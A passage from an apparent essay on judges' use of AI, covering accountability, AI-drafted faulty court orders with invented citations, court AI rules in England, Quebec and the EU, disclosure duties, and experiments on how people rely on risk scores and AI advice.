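Liu and Li propose that drafting in this order may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what judges already believe. Their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence, so the danger is plausible but not yet firmly established. Law clerks also write up decisions that judges have already made, but a good clerk who finds the photograph will tell the judge. A judge could get a similar check from a model by also asking it for the best judgment in the tenant's favour, and reading that before she revises the original draft.

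Asking for a second draft takes time. Zheng (2026) reports that Shenzhen's judges, working with the city's AI system, handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and that courts in dozens more Chinese cities are to get the system. At about three cases per working day, few judges will ask for a second draft unless their court requires it.

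## Accountability as a source of trust

A Shenzhen judge who signs a judgment drafted by AI remains accountable for it, and most courts that let judges use AI assure the public of something similar. Accountability means answering for a decision, having it reviewed, and bearing the consequences if it was bad. If all three are effective, a party may have good reason to trust a decision even though the tool behind it makes mistakes and nobody can explain how the tool works.

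### How accountability can justify trust

Being accountable for a decision means having to explain and defend it, in one's own name, to someone entitled to ask. Suppose a judge detains a defendant after seeing a high score from a secret formula. If she has to give reasons that justify detention without relying on the score, his lawyer can challenge them without knowing how the formula works. The duty to explain also affects how she decides. If she expects to have to say why a text reminder of his court date would not have been enough, she has to consider that option before detaining him.

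Review lets someone else change the decision, so it can justify trust in the final result even when the first decision is unreliable. Suppose a judge working with an AI tool gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, the losing party appeals in 40 of those, and the appeal court corrects 30. That leaves 70 errors, the same number as if the judge had been right 93% of the time and nobody could appeal. But 60 of the 100 people never appealed, perhaps because they had no lawyer or didn't notice the mistake. Review also catches fewer errors when the reviewer tends to miss the same things as the judge. For example, if the tool's summary of a file leaves out a photograph, an appeal judge who has the same tool summarise the file may miss it too.

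Consequences give a judge a reason to check the tool's work even when nobody is watching. Let $q$ be the chance that the tool has made an error, $r$ the chance that someone notices it after publication, $L$ what being caught costs the judge, and $c$ the cost of checking. A judge who cared only about her own interests would check when

$$q \times r \times L > c.$$

If checking a draft takes a judge ten minutes, the tool errs in one draft out of 100, and half of all errors come to light, then the risk of being caught justifies the check only if being caught would cause her more than 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, of trouble. If the tool improves to one error in 1,000 drafts, the figure rises to 333 hours. So as the tool improves, the risk of being caught gives her less reason to check it. Most judges presumably check because they care about getting cases right. This motive matters for trust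 because Baier would say that people who count on a judge's fear are relying on her and not trusting her.

### Whether a signature is enough

On a simple view, AI does not change accountability, because signing the judgment makes the judge responsible for it. In a South African case that Mawson describes, *FJL v TGO*, Judge Ingrid Opperman wrote that "responsibility for accuracy in all respects rests with the author".

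Holding the judge who signs a decision accountable settles whom to blame for a mistake, but it doesn't show that she was able to catch it. To catch a mistake, she needs the authority to reject the AI tool's output, time to check it, information to check it against, and a reason to disagree.

Judges nearly always have the formal authority, but a new magistrate has less authority in practice if the chief judge expects everyone to follow the local matrix. A clerk who checks drafts for a judge also has less in practice.

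Time is scarcer, since a Shenzhen judge handling about three cases per working day has less than three hours for each, including any hearing. If a draft cites 15 authorities and she needs four minutes to look up each one, the citations alone take an hour. In August 2026, Quebec's chief judges signed the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, guidelines on judges' use of generative AI, which warn that the need to check everything can cancel out the time a tool appears to save.

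Judges need information from a source other than the tool to check its output. A judge who has read only the tool's summary can notice that it contradicts itself, but not that it leaves out, for example, a tenant's photograph.

A reason to disagree is the hardest condition to meet. A judge with authority, time and the whole file may still find nothing wrong with a fluent draft, because nothing prompts her to look for problems. A view she formed beforehand, an objection from a party who has seen the output, or a draft arguing the other side could prompt her. Office routines can also discourage disagreement. Northpointe told agencies to record a reason whenever staff disagreed with a computed risk. If staff can agree without giving a reason, disagreeing takes more work, and that may be enough to make them agree when they are busy.

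The Quebec guidelines address this with an optional checklist, and only the judge sees her answers. Before using AI, she asks herself whether she has done her own analysis and kept a record of it, and whether she is free to discard any of the AI's suggestions without justifying herself.

### Two faulty orders in American courts

In 2025, two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI in preparing orders that contained serious errors. Both judges had procedures that should have caught the errors.

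Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary order on 20 July that blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The order named plaintiffs who were not in the case, misquoted the law and cited cases that don't appear to exist, according to a local news report that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025). The defendants asked for a correction, and the court replaced the order three days after issuing it.

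Three months later, in a letter of 21 October, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public information on the docket, the court's list of filings. The court had then published an early draft without the usual reviews and citation checks. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

The other judge was Julien Neals in New Jersey, whose withdrawn opinion concerned a securities claim against CorMedix. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and against a chambers policy that Neals had given staff only orally. Again, the court had published an unreviewed draft. Neals wrote that the defence lawyers pointed out the errors in a letter three weeks after the opinion appeared, although Gultekin-Várkonyi credits him with detecting them.

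Both judges wrote their explanations in reply to questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, rather than for the parties. They replied through the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The parties received a corrected order in one case and a new opinion in the other. The new CorMedix opinion has a footnote about the withdrawn draft, but the sentence Neals quotes from that footnote does not mention AI.

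The Mississippi defendants also wanted the faulty order kept on the record. Wingate removed it from public view, saying he did not want anyone to cite it, though a copy survives as an exhibit to a later motion. In August he had described the mistakes as "clerical". Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* quotes Senator Grassley as "troubled" that Wingate had "declined to meaningfully address the defendants' concerns". Grassley contrasted Wingate with an attorney who had been made to explain errors under oath.

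Review worked in both cases, but only because the losing side had lawyers who read the text closely. A prisoner representing himself might not have known that a quotation was false. The consequences fell mainly on junior staff. Both judges wrote that they had taken action over the conduct of the person who used the tool. Neither letter mentions a penalty for the judge or identifies who published the unreviewed draft.

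The judges chose different remedies. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Neals put his ban on generative AI for research and drafting in writing, which dismayed some advocates of the technology. A written ban is clearer than an oral one, but an intern had already ignored the oral one. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and has staff print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. Staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, so this check should catch invented cases whether they came from Perplexity, ChatGPT or a clerk.

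### Invented cases in Quebec

The Quebec judgment that *La Presse* reported on in March 2026 shows how a court can review a decision without knowing whether the judge used AI. The judgment, worth more than $120 million, ended a commercial fraud case. The defendants have appealed, alleging that it cites Supreme Court of Canada decisions that don't exist, according to *Where's the source for this?*, an article in *National*, the Canadian Bar Association's magazine. Lee wrote that the judge had used AI, but *National* reports that nobody has confirmed this. The appeal judges may not need to know, because they can look up the cited cases and, if those are missing, decide whether the judgment stands without them.

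In August 2025, the Montreal arbitrator Michel Jeanniot decided a healthcare dispute in an award that cited court decisions invented by an AI tool. On 22 April 2026, Judge Martin Sheehan annulled the award and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026).

Sheehan's judgment, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), rests on a broader principle, though he could have treated the false citations as ordinary mistakes of law. Barry Sookman's *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision* (2026) explains that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person make the decision, because a litigant has had a real hearing only if the person who hears the case also decides it. Arbitration Matters'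 *Québec – Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process* adds that Sheehan cited Canadian Judicial Council guidelines that forbid delegating decisions to computer programs.

On this principle, a party could object even to an accurate award if the arbitrator had let the machine decide. That would be much harder to prove, because an accurate award contains no invented cases to reveal the machine's role. The party in this case won its challenge but had to start again more than eight months after the original award.

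### Suing the judge

Yona's *No Can Sue* recounts how T. Matthew Phillips sued a Nevada judge, Mari Parlade, in federal court for allegedly delegating her decision to AI. Parlade had denied five of his motions in a family case as frivolous because they lacked a heading that local rules require. Phillips said the motions did have the heading, but not in capital letters, and he took this as proof that an AI had read them and the judge had not. He argued that a ruling made entirely by AI was not a judicial act.

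On 12 August 2026 Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the claim for good. American judges have absolute immunity from such suits, even if they acted maliciously or exceeded their authority, unless the act was not judicial or was done in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, explains that to decide whether an act is judicial, courts consider whether it is a normal judicial function, whether it took place in the judge's chambers, whether it concerned a case before the judge, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with the judge in her official role. Issuing a ruling in a pending case easily qualified.

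Every part of this test concerns the kind of act and its setting, not how the judge made up her mind. Navarro therefore did not need to find out whether Parlade had used AI, and did not. Berman notes that no fact in the decision supports the accusation. The heading is weak evidence, since a hurried clerk scanning for capital letters could have made the same mistake.

There is a good reason for immunity. If losing parties could sue judges for damages, a judge might favour whichever side looked more likely to sue. Instead of suing the judge, a party is usually expected to challenge the ruling, by appealing or asking a higher court for a writ. The winning party in Montreal did roughly that. But someone who challenges a ruling on the ground that a machine made it needs evidence, and Phillips had only the capital letters. The immunity ruling doesn't settle whether a judge may lawfully hand a decision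 to AI, but it does mean that a judge who did so would not have to pay the losing party damages.

### Rules in England, Quebec and the European Union

Rules made for AI in court mostly try to prevent such cases. They differ in how much they leave to the individual judge.

| | England and Wales | Quebec | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Position statement of October 2026 | Recommendations of August 2026 | Binding law, with the main duties for court tools postponed |
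| Who approves tools | A central steering group | Nobody yet, so the judge chooses | The maker must meet the Act's standards, and the court chooses |
| Who has duties | The responsible judge and the bodies that adopt tools | The judge | The maker and the court or agency that uses the tool |

In England and Wales, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026) reports that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve any AI-generated material and remains fully accountable for it. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and must not access the web. A steering group under the lead judge for AI assesses each new product or use and hears concerns about it. Pilots have tested how much human checking the outputs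 need, which a judge would struggle to work out alone.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary wrote the position statement mainly for senior judges and the officials who adopt tools with them. According to Chambers' *Digital explainer*, separate guidance covers individual judges, who must take full personal responsibility for everything issued in their name.

Quebec's judges have no approved tool. The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that the March judgment helped create a sense of urgency about setting rules. The guidelines that followed are strict in tone. Judges must keep AI out of their decisions and reasons, and "no error can be attributed to the tool used". But the courts describe the guidelines as recommendations in the accompanying announcement, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle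 générative par les juges* (2026). The guidelines contain no penalties and give parties no new remedy.

The guidelines allow some summaries if they are strictly descriptive. An AI tool may report who said what and in what order, but only the judge may decide what is relevant or credible. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because a two-page summary of a day's testimony has to leave most of it out, and choosing what to leave out involves judging what is relevant.

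Confidentiality narrows the permitted uses further. Judges should not enter draft judgments or notes on a current case into an AI tool, and the checklist warns that the protected categories cover nearly all material from a judge's deliberations. Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) reports lawyer Dmitry Shniger's criticism that the guidelines list prohibitions without telling judges how to use the technology properly. That is a little unfair to the checklist, which takes judges through eight steps, although a judge who follows them faithfully will usually end up not using AI.

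The EU's AI Act is more detailed. It classes as high-risk any AI system meant to help a court research and interpret facts or law, or apply the law to a case. Tools for purely administrative work, such as anonymising judgments, are exempt. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to give users enough information to interpret the output. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, override it and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated output over other evidence. Under Article 26, the court or agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules cover most of what a signer needs, but they guarantee her enough time only if "support" includes it.

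Unlike Quebec's guidelines, Article 86 gives anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Gultekin-Várkonyi argues that oversight and explanation may remain largely formal unless people have effective ways to scrutinise what the system produces.

The high-risk duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. On that timetable, courts and their suppliers do not have to meet these duties yet. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has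 little practical force until the rules on those systems take effect.

Other European rules already apply. Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions with legal effects that are based solely on automated processing, and a separate directive has a similar rule for criminal justice.

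The word "solely" seems to let a court avoid these rules by having a judge sign off on an automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it to decide whether to grant a loan, even though the lender formally made the decision. The case concerned loans, and it is uncertain how far its reasoning extends to a judge who nearly always follows a risk score.

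### Who has to disclose the use of AI

Courts demand more openness about AI from parties than from judges. In Canada, the Federal Court and courts in Manitoba, Yukon and Nova Scotia require parties who use AI to prepare court documents to declare it in writing, according to Osler's *Plaidoiries générées par l'IA*. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council recommended in October 2026 that witnesses of fact and experts be required to declare AI use in their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026).

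Judges mostly decide for themselves whether to disclose their use of AI. The first guidance for English judges, from December 2023, said that they are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. American federal judges received interim guidance in July 2025, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised for Grassley. That guidance recommends that they consider whether to disclose AI use, and to whom. Under Quebec's checklist, judges consider whether disclosing their AI use would damage public trust, which they can do without disclosing anything.

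Neals points out that common research tools now have AI functions that users can't avoid, so under a general duty to disclose AI use, every judgment would soon end with the same sentence. Disclosure could also lead to disputes about how the judge worked instead of whether she was right.

Secrecy about AI use makes review harder. In February 2026 a federal appeal court was considering a Texas election case. The trial judge had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he used AI as an "adjunct" in an election case, but Judge Edith Jones wrote that it was uncertain whether this was the same one, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). The appeal court had only a newspaper interview to go on, and the parties presumably knew no more.

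A specific disclosure is much more useful than a general one. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, the South African case about car payments, the borrower said the bank had not credited some of his manual payments. The judge had ChatGPT compare his records with the bank's ledger and found that the bank had credited them. Mawson quotes the judge's statement that the reconciliation came from the chatbot and that the judge had "interrogated" it. The borrower lost the car, but he knows which part of the judgment a machine produced, and an accountant could check it in an afternoon. If the judgment had included only a note that the court "may use AI tools", he would not have known which part to check.

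A reasonable duty to disclose would cover AI output about the facts or people in the case, which a party could correct, but not spelling checks or general legal searches. Disclosure would also have to come before the judgment wherever possible, because a party who learns of a mistake afterwards has to pay for an appeal.

### How fear of blame changes reliance

Accountability also affects how much judges rely on a tool. If a judge releases a defendant who then hurts someone, the mistake is visible and may be reported in the newspapers, but if a judge jails a defendant who would have returned to court, no one sees the mistake. A tool's recommendation can change how much blame a judge expects for the visible mistake.

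The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges in Kentucky, who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports that, in marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient bail decision about 50% more likely. If judges had been lenient in 30 of 100 such cases, they would now be lenient in 45. Albright's explanation is that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if a release turns out badly.

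A simple model shows how this could work. Let $p$ be the chance that the defendant reoffends if released, $b$ the blame the judge then expects, and $d$ what it costs her, in conscience or otherwise, to detain someone. She releases the defendant if

$$p \times b < d, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < \frac{d}{b}.$$

If a judge considers the blame for a release that goes wrong five times as bad as detaining someone, she releases defendants whose risk is below 20%. If the tool recommends release and this removes a fifth of the blame, the limit rises to 25%. If the tool recommends detention and overriding it would double the blame, the limit falls to 10%. Her estimate of the risk is the same each time, so she is relying on the tool without necessarily trusting it.

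If fear of headlines had been leading judges to jail too many people, a lenient recommendation would partly correct that. But a recommendation protects a judge from blame whether or not it is any good. A possible alternative to Albright's explanation is that judges read a recommendation as a policy they were expected to follow.

Ozer and colleagues tested whether people blame a judge less for following an algorithm. They told 2,765 Americans about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. Respondents then rated how much they blamed the judge.

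Respondents blamed the judge more when she agreed with the algorithm than when she decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. When she overrode it, the increase was about 6%. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but not instead of the judge. The differences in blame for the judge were small, and a second experiment found no significant effect. Some respondents seem to have blamed the judge more because they thought she had given up her own judgment.

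The experiment doesn't refute Albright, because her explanation depends on what judges expect. A judge may follow a score because she wrongly believes it will protect her. She may also care less about the average survey respondent than about an opponent at the next election, who could easily run an advertisement about a warning she ignored.

### When the human takes the blame for the system

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised the opposite worry in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot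 disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with because of automation. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors.

Judges have more control than those pilots. They have hours or weeks instead of minutes, and most can refuse to use the tool. Their position is closer to the pilots' when a court sets a caseload they can meet only by accepting the tool's drafts, but holds each judge responsible for every line. A judge in that position has the authority to disagree with a draft but lacks the time to do so, and her signature mostly protects whoever set the caseload and bought the software from blame.

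Albright's and Elish's accounts can both be true of the same court. A judge may follow a score because she expects it to shield her from blame, and then find that the public blames her anyway, as Ozer and colleagues' respondents did. Blame can also pass to someone more junior. The New Jersey intern chose to use ChatGPT against the rules and so was not simply a crumple zone, but an intern does not normally control whether a court publishes an unreviewed draft.

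The companies that make the models are largely absent from these cases. A writer in National complains that the companies know their products invent court cases and respond with a small notice that AI can make mistakes. The companies don't have to give the parties reasons, and no appeal court reviews their work.

Courts can still spread accountability more widely within their own institutions. The American interim guidance reminds both those who approve AI tools and those who use them that they are accountable for the work. In England, a judge who misses an error in a Copilot summary has to answer for it, but the steering group can also ask why the tool made the error and whether other judges should stop using it. A Quebec judge in the same position has chosen the tool, set its privacy options and checked its output without such help.

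## Calibrated reliance and how experiments test it

In a hybrid procedure, the quality of a decision depends on the tool and on how well the judge uses its advice. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, point out that in many fields a person is much more likely to keep the final choice and receive advice from a machine than to be replaced by one, although political debate often centres on replacement. A judge who uses the advice well shows calibrated reliance, which means that she follows it when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong, as far as her information allows. She over-relies if she follows wrong advice that she should have rejected, and under-relies if she rejects right advice that she should have followed.

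### Stated trust, agreement, accuracy and influence

What people say about their reliance on AI is a poor guide to what they do, although asking them is the easiest way to study it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

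Researchers can instead record how often a person's final decision matches the tool's advice. This measures agreement, but a judge who agrees with a tool in nine cases out of ten may have reached the same answers without it. Researchers can also measure accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, 16 of which reported accuracy. Accuracy alone can't show whether someone used the advice well, because a person who copies a good tool without reading the case will also be right most of the time.

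When the advice is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first answer towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}.$$

Suppose a judge has a sentence of 24 months in mind, an algorithm recommends 36, and she settles on 30. She has moved 6 of the 12 months toward the recommendation, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it.

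When the advice is close to the first answer, the formula can give a large weight to a small change. If the algorithm had recommended 25 months and the judge had moved from 24 to 26, the weight would be 2. The weight also doesn't show whether she was wise to move. No later event will prove that 36 months was the right sentence, so here the weight measures only the algorithm's influence.

### Two judges and a hundred cases

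Researchers can learn more from yes-or-no questions with known answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They count only the cases in which the first answer differed from the advice, because when the two agree nobody can tell which of them the person relied on. They then calculate two rates:

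- **Correct reliance on AI** is how often a person switches to the advice when her first answer was wrong and the advice is right.
- **Correct self-reliance** is how often she keeps her answer when it was right and the advice is wrong.

Suppose two judges decide the same 100 yes-or-no cases with the same tool. Each judge alone would get 70 right, and the tool gets 80. The judges reconsider only when the tool disagrees with them.

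| | Cases | Judge A switches | Judge B switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both right | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge and tool both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the tool right | 20 | 12 | 15 |
| Only the judge right | 10 | 6 | 3 |

Each judge switches 18 times and ends up agreeing with the tool in 88 cases. Their reliance on the tool is the same by either measure, but Judge A finishes with $60 + 12 + 4 = 76$ right answers and Judge B with $60 + 15 + 7 = 82$.

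| | Judge A | Judge B | Someone who always follows the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that match the tool | 88 | 88 | 100 |
| Correct reliance on AI | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| Correct self-reliance | 40% | 70% | 0% |
| Right answers | 76 | 82 | 80 |

Judge A follows advice 60% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the first rate by the second. A result of 1, like Judge A's, means that a person is equally likely to follow right and wrong advice. She would have done just as well, on average, by switching to the advised answer at random in 60% of disagreements. Judge B's result is 2.5, which means she follows right advice at two and a half times the rate she follows wrong advice.

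A before-and-after comparison would show that Judge A improved from 70 right answers to 76 with the tool, but she would have got 80 by always following it. Only Judge B does better than the tool alone, and she is still well short of the 90 she would get by choosing correctly in every disagreement. Schemmer and colleagues say that people rely on a tool appropriately only if, like Judge B, they do better with it than either they or the tool would alone.

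In their own experiment, 200 people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with an AI's help. Half of them also saw which words had most influenced the AI. This explanation raised correct reliance on AI from 30% to 39%. Correct self-reliance was 72% without the explanation and 69% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Stated trust barely differed between the groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour. People and AI together did not do significantly better than people alone in either group.

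Participants in this experiment had good reason to be cautious, because the researchers chose 16 reviews on which the AI was right only half the time. It normally classified 86% of reviews correctly. If the people who saw explanations had kept the same habits with the AI at its normal accuracy, they would have been right about 67% of the time, assuming that their mistakes and the AI's were unrelated. Always following it would have made them right 86% of the time, so caution that does little harm with an inaccurate AI can lead to many more mistakes with an accurate one.

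A judge at a bail hearing can't get perfect scores on both rates. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person might notice, from random errors, which nobody can detect in advance. If all of a tool's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow it if it was more accurate than the judge, and never follow it if it was less accurate. Risk scores have both kinds of error. A judge may notice that a clerk has entered someone else's conviction, but she can't foresee that a defendant with an ordinary record will oversleep on the day of his trial.

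A risk score is also seldom simply right or wrong. If a tool gives a defendant a 40% risk of missing court and he appears, the tool hasn't made a mistake. The two rates therefore suit recommendations such as "release", but experiments on probabilities need a different measure.

### Lay people with a risk score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 Americans recruited online to estimate how likely real defendants were to miss court or be rearrested if released. Each participant read short descriptions of 25 defendants. One of the two groups also saw a risk score that a computer had calculated from five facts in each description: age, type of offence, earlier arrests, earlier convictions and missed court dates. The score had an AUC of 0.67, similar to that of tools in use.

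Participants earned more for better estimates. The reward for each was

$$1 - (\text{prediction} - \text{outcome})^2,$$

where the outcome was 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested and 0 if not. For example, an estimate of 30% earned 0.91 if the defendant stayed out of trouble and 0.51 if he did not. Under this rule, people do best on average by giving their honest estimate.

| | Average reward | False positive rate |
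|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score helped, but people who had it still did worse than the score alone. Fewer than a quarter of them beat it over their 25 cases.

Green and Chen measured the score's influence by comparing the two groups. For example, if people without the score put a defendant's risk at 40% and the score was 20%, the gap was 20 points. If people who saw the score answered 28%, it had moved them 12 of those points, an influence of 0.6. The average influence was 0.61, so people gave the score more weight than their own judgment. They could generally tell how strongly it had influenced them, but their ratings of its accuracy had no significant relationship with how accurate it had been in the cases they saw. They also tended to do worse the more confident they were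 in their own predictions.

The score's influence also depended on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than the estimate people made without it, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When the score was lower, its influence did not differ by race. People also predicted higher than the score 30% of the time for Black defendants and 22% of the time for white defendants.

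Green and Chen traced the second pattern to facts such as earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which were more common among the Black defendants. Participants raised their estimates because of these facts, although the score already included them. After controlling for these facts, Green and Chen found no significant relationship between a defendant's race and how far participants departed from the score. A judge could make the same mistake without hostility towards Black defendants, and testing the score alone would not reveal it.

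These participants had little to add to the score, because there was no hearing and the descriptions contained almost nothing that wasn't already included in it, except race and gender. Copying the score was therefore a good strategy, and the ten people who said they had done so earned the highest average reward. A real judge may have other information, such as that the defendant's sister will drive him to court, so the experiment doesn't show that judges would do worse than a score. But it gives little support to the common claim that a person with the final say will notice when the tool is wrong.

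### Scores as anchors

A number can pull a person's estimate towards it even when the number is irrelevant, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a 2006 experiment, Birte Englich and colleagues had judges throw a pair of loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Judges who threw a low number gave an average sentence of five months, and those who threw a high number gave an average of eight months.

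The computer scientists Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo tested whether COMPAS scores have a similar effect. They first asked 225 Americans, recruited online, to predict whether 40 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. People who didn't see its scores were right 54.2% of the time, and those who did were right 51.0% of the time. A third group, which saw the scores with a warning like the one from *Loomis* about minority defendants, was right 53.5% of the time. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

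Vaccaro and Waldo then found that the scores did influence people's judgments. They showed the same 40 defendants to new participants, after lowering every score by three points for one group and raising it by three for the other, within the limits of the scale. The participants' own ratings of risk averaged 3.88 in the group with low scores and 5.96 in the group with high ones, a difference of about two points.

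Together, the experiments suggest that a score can change people's estimates without making their predictions more accurate. Anchoring moves estimates towards a score whether the score is right or wrong. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner, found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form. If the mistake had raised his score, it could have affected the parole board's impression of him even if every member tried to look at his whole record.

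### Lawyers and police officers with three advisers

Few experiments have tested people who work in criminal justice. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports an autumn 2022 survey of 1,019 Americans with experience in law or law enforcement. Many were lawyers, paralegals or police officers, but fewer than 3% had been judges.

In one task, participants estimated how likely each of eight defendants was to commit another felony. They then received a forecast and could revise their estimate. The forecast for a given defendant was always the same number, but it was randomly attributed to a survey of 286 people, a judge with more than ten years' experience, or an algorithm based on thousands of past cases.

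Most respondents (79%) gave the advice a weight below 0.5, meaning they preferred their own judgment. Respondents gave the algorithm's advice about 6% more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12% more than the survey's. Kennedy had found the same gap between algorithm and judge in an earlier experiment with the general public. Legal experience did not make people less willing to take an algorithm's advice.

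Their written comments were much more sceptical than their behaviour. One respondent wrote that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had changed their predictions to match the algorithm's exactly. Another called algorithms "good" but gave the advice no weight. Kennedy and colleagues describe this as a gap between stated and behavioural trust. It could equally be a gap between trust and reliance, since a lawyer may doubt a forecast and still think it is better than her own guess.

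In another task, respondents decided whether to issue a search warrant after a source identified a suspect with 75% confidence. They were about 5% more willing to issue it when the source was facial recognition software than when it was an anonymous informant. An eyewitness who had looked through a book of mugshots had almost exactly the same effect as the software.

The algorithm had less influence in sentencing. Respondents read about a first-time offender who had admitted conspiring to transport cocaine. State guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, but an adviser recommended two. Respondents chose sentences closer to two years when the adviser was a prosecutor or a probation officer than when it was a judge or an algorithm. Kennedy and colleagues offer several explanations. People may accept an algorithm's forecast but not its recommendation about what someone deserves. A plea for leniency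 may also be more convincing from a prosecutor, because prosecutors usually ask for longer sentences.

These tasks measured which sources people listened to, but not whether they were right to listen. Giving every source the same forecast kept the comparison clean, but it meant that no source had better numbers than another. Respondents could judge the sources only by their descriptions, and a forecast based on thousands of records does sound better than a survey of 286 people.

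### Jurors between a judge and a machine

Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, gave participants conflicting advice from two advisers. The participants were Japanese adults acting as citizen jurors, who in Japan decide sentences together with professional judges. They read about a killing and learned that an experienced judge recommended prison and an AI recommended a suspended sentence, or the reverse. They then chose a number from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

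Watamura and colleagues expected jurors to side with the judge when a case called for sympathy, because people think AI is bad at understanding feelings. In one version of the first experiment, the defendant had killed a husband who regularly beat her. In the other, she had killed a sick husband because she was fed up with caring for him. The circumstances mattered a great deal, with average answers of 3.43 for the abused wife and 5.20 for the other defendant. But whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no significant difference. A second experiment, about men who had killed their mothers, had the same result.

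This may mean that jurors gave the judge and the AI equal weight, or that they ignored both. Suppose a juror would choose 5 on her own and gives each adviser a weight of $w$. One recommends 8 and the other 1, so she ends up at

$$(1 - 2w) \times 5 + w \times 8 + w \times 1 = 5 - w,$$

whichever adviser recommended prison. If she ignores them both, $w$ is 0 and she answers 5. If she gives each a weight of 0.4, she answers 4.6. In either case, swapping the advisers changes nothing. Some jurors would have had to hear from only one adviser, or from none, to settle the question, and the experiments had no such groups.

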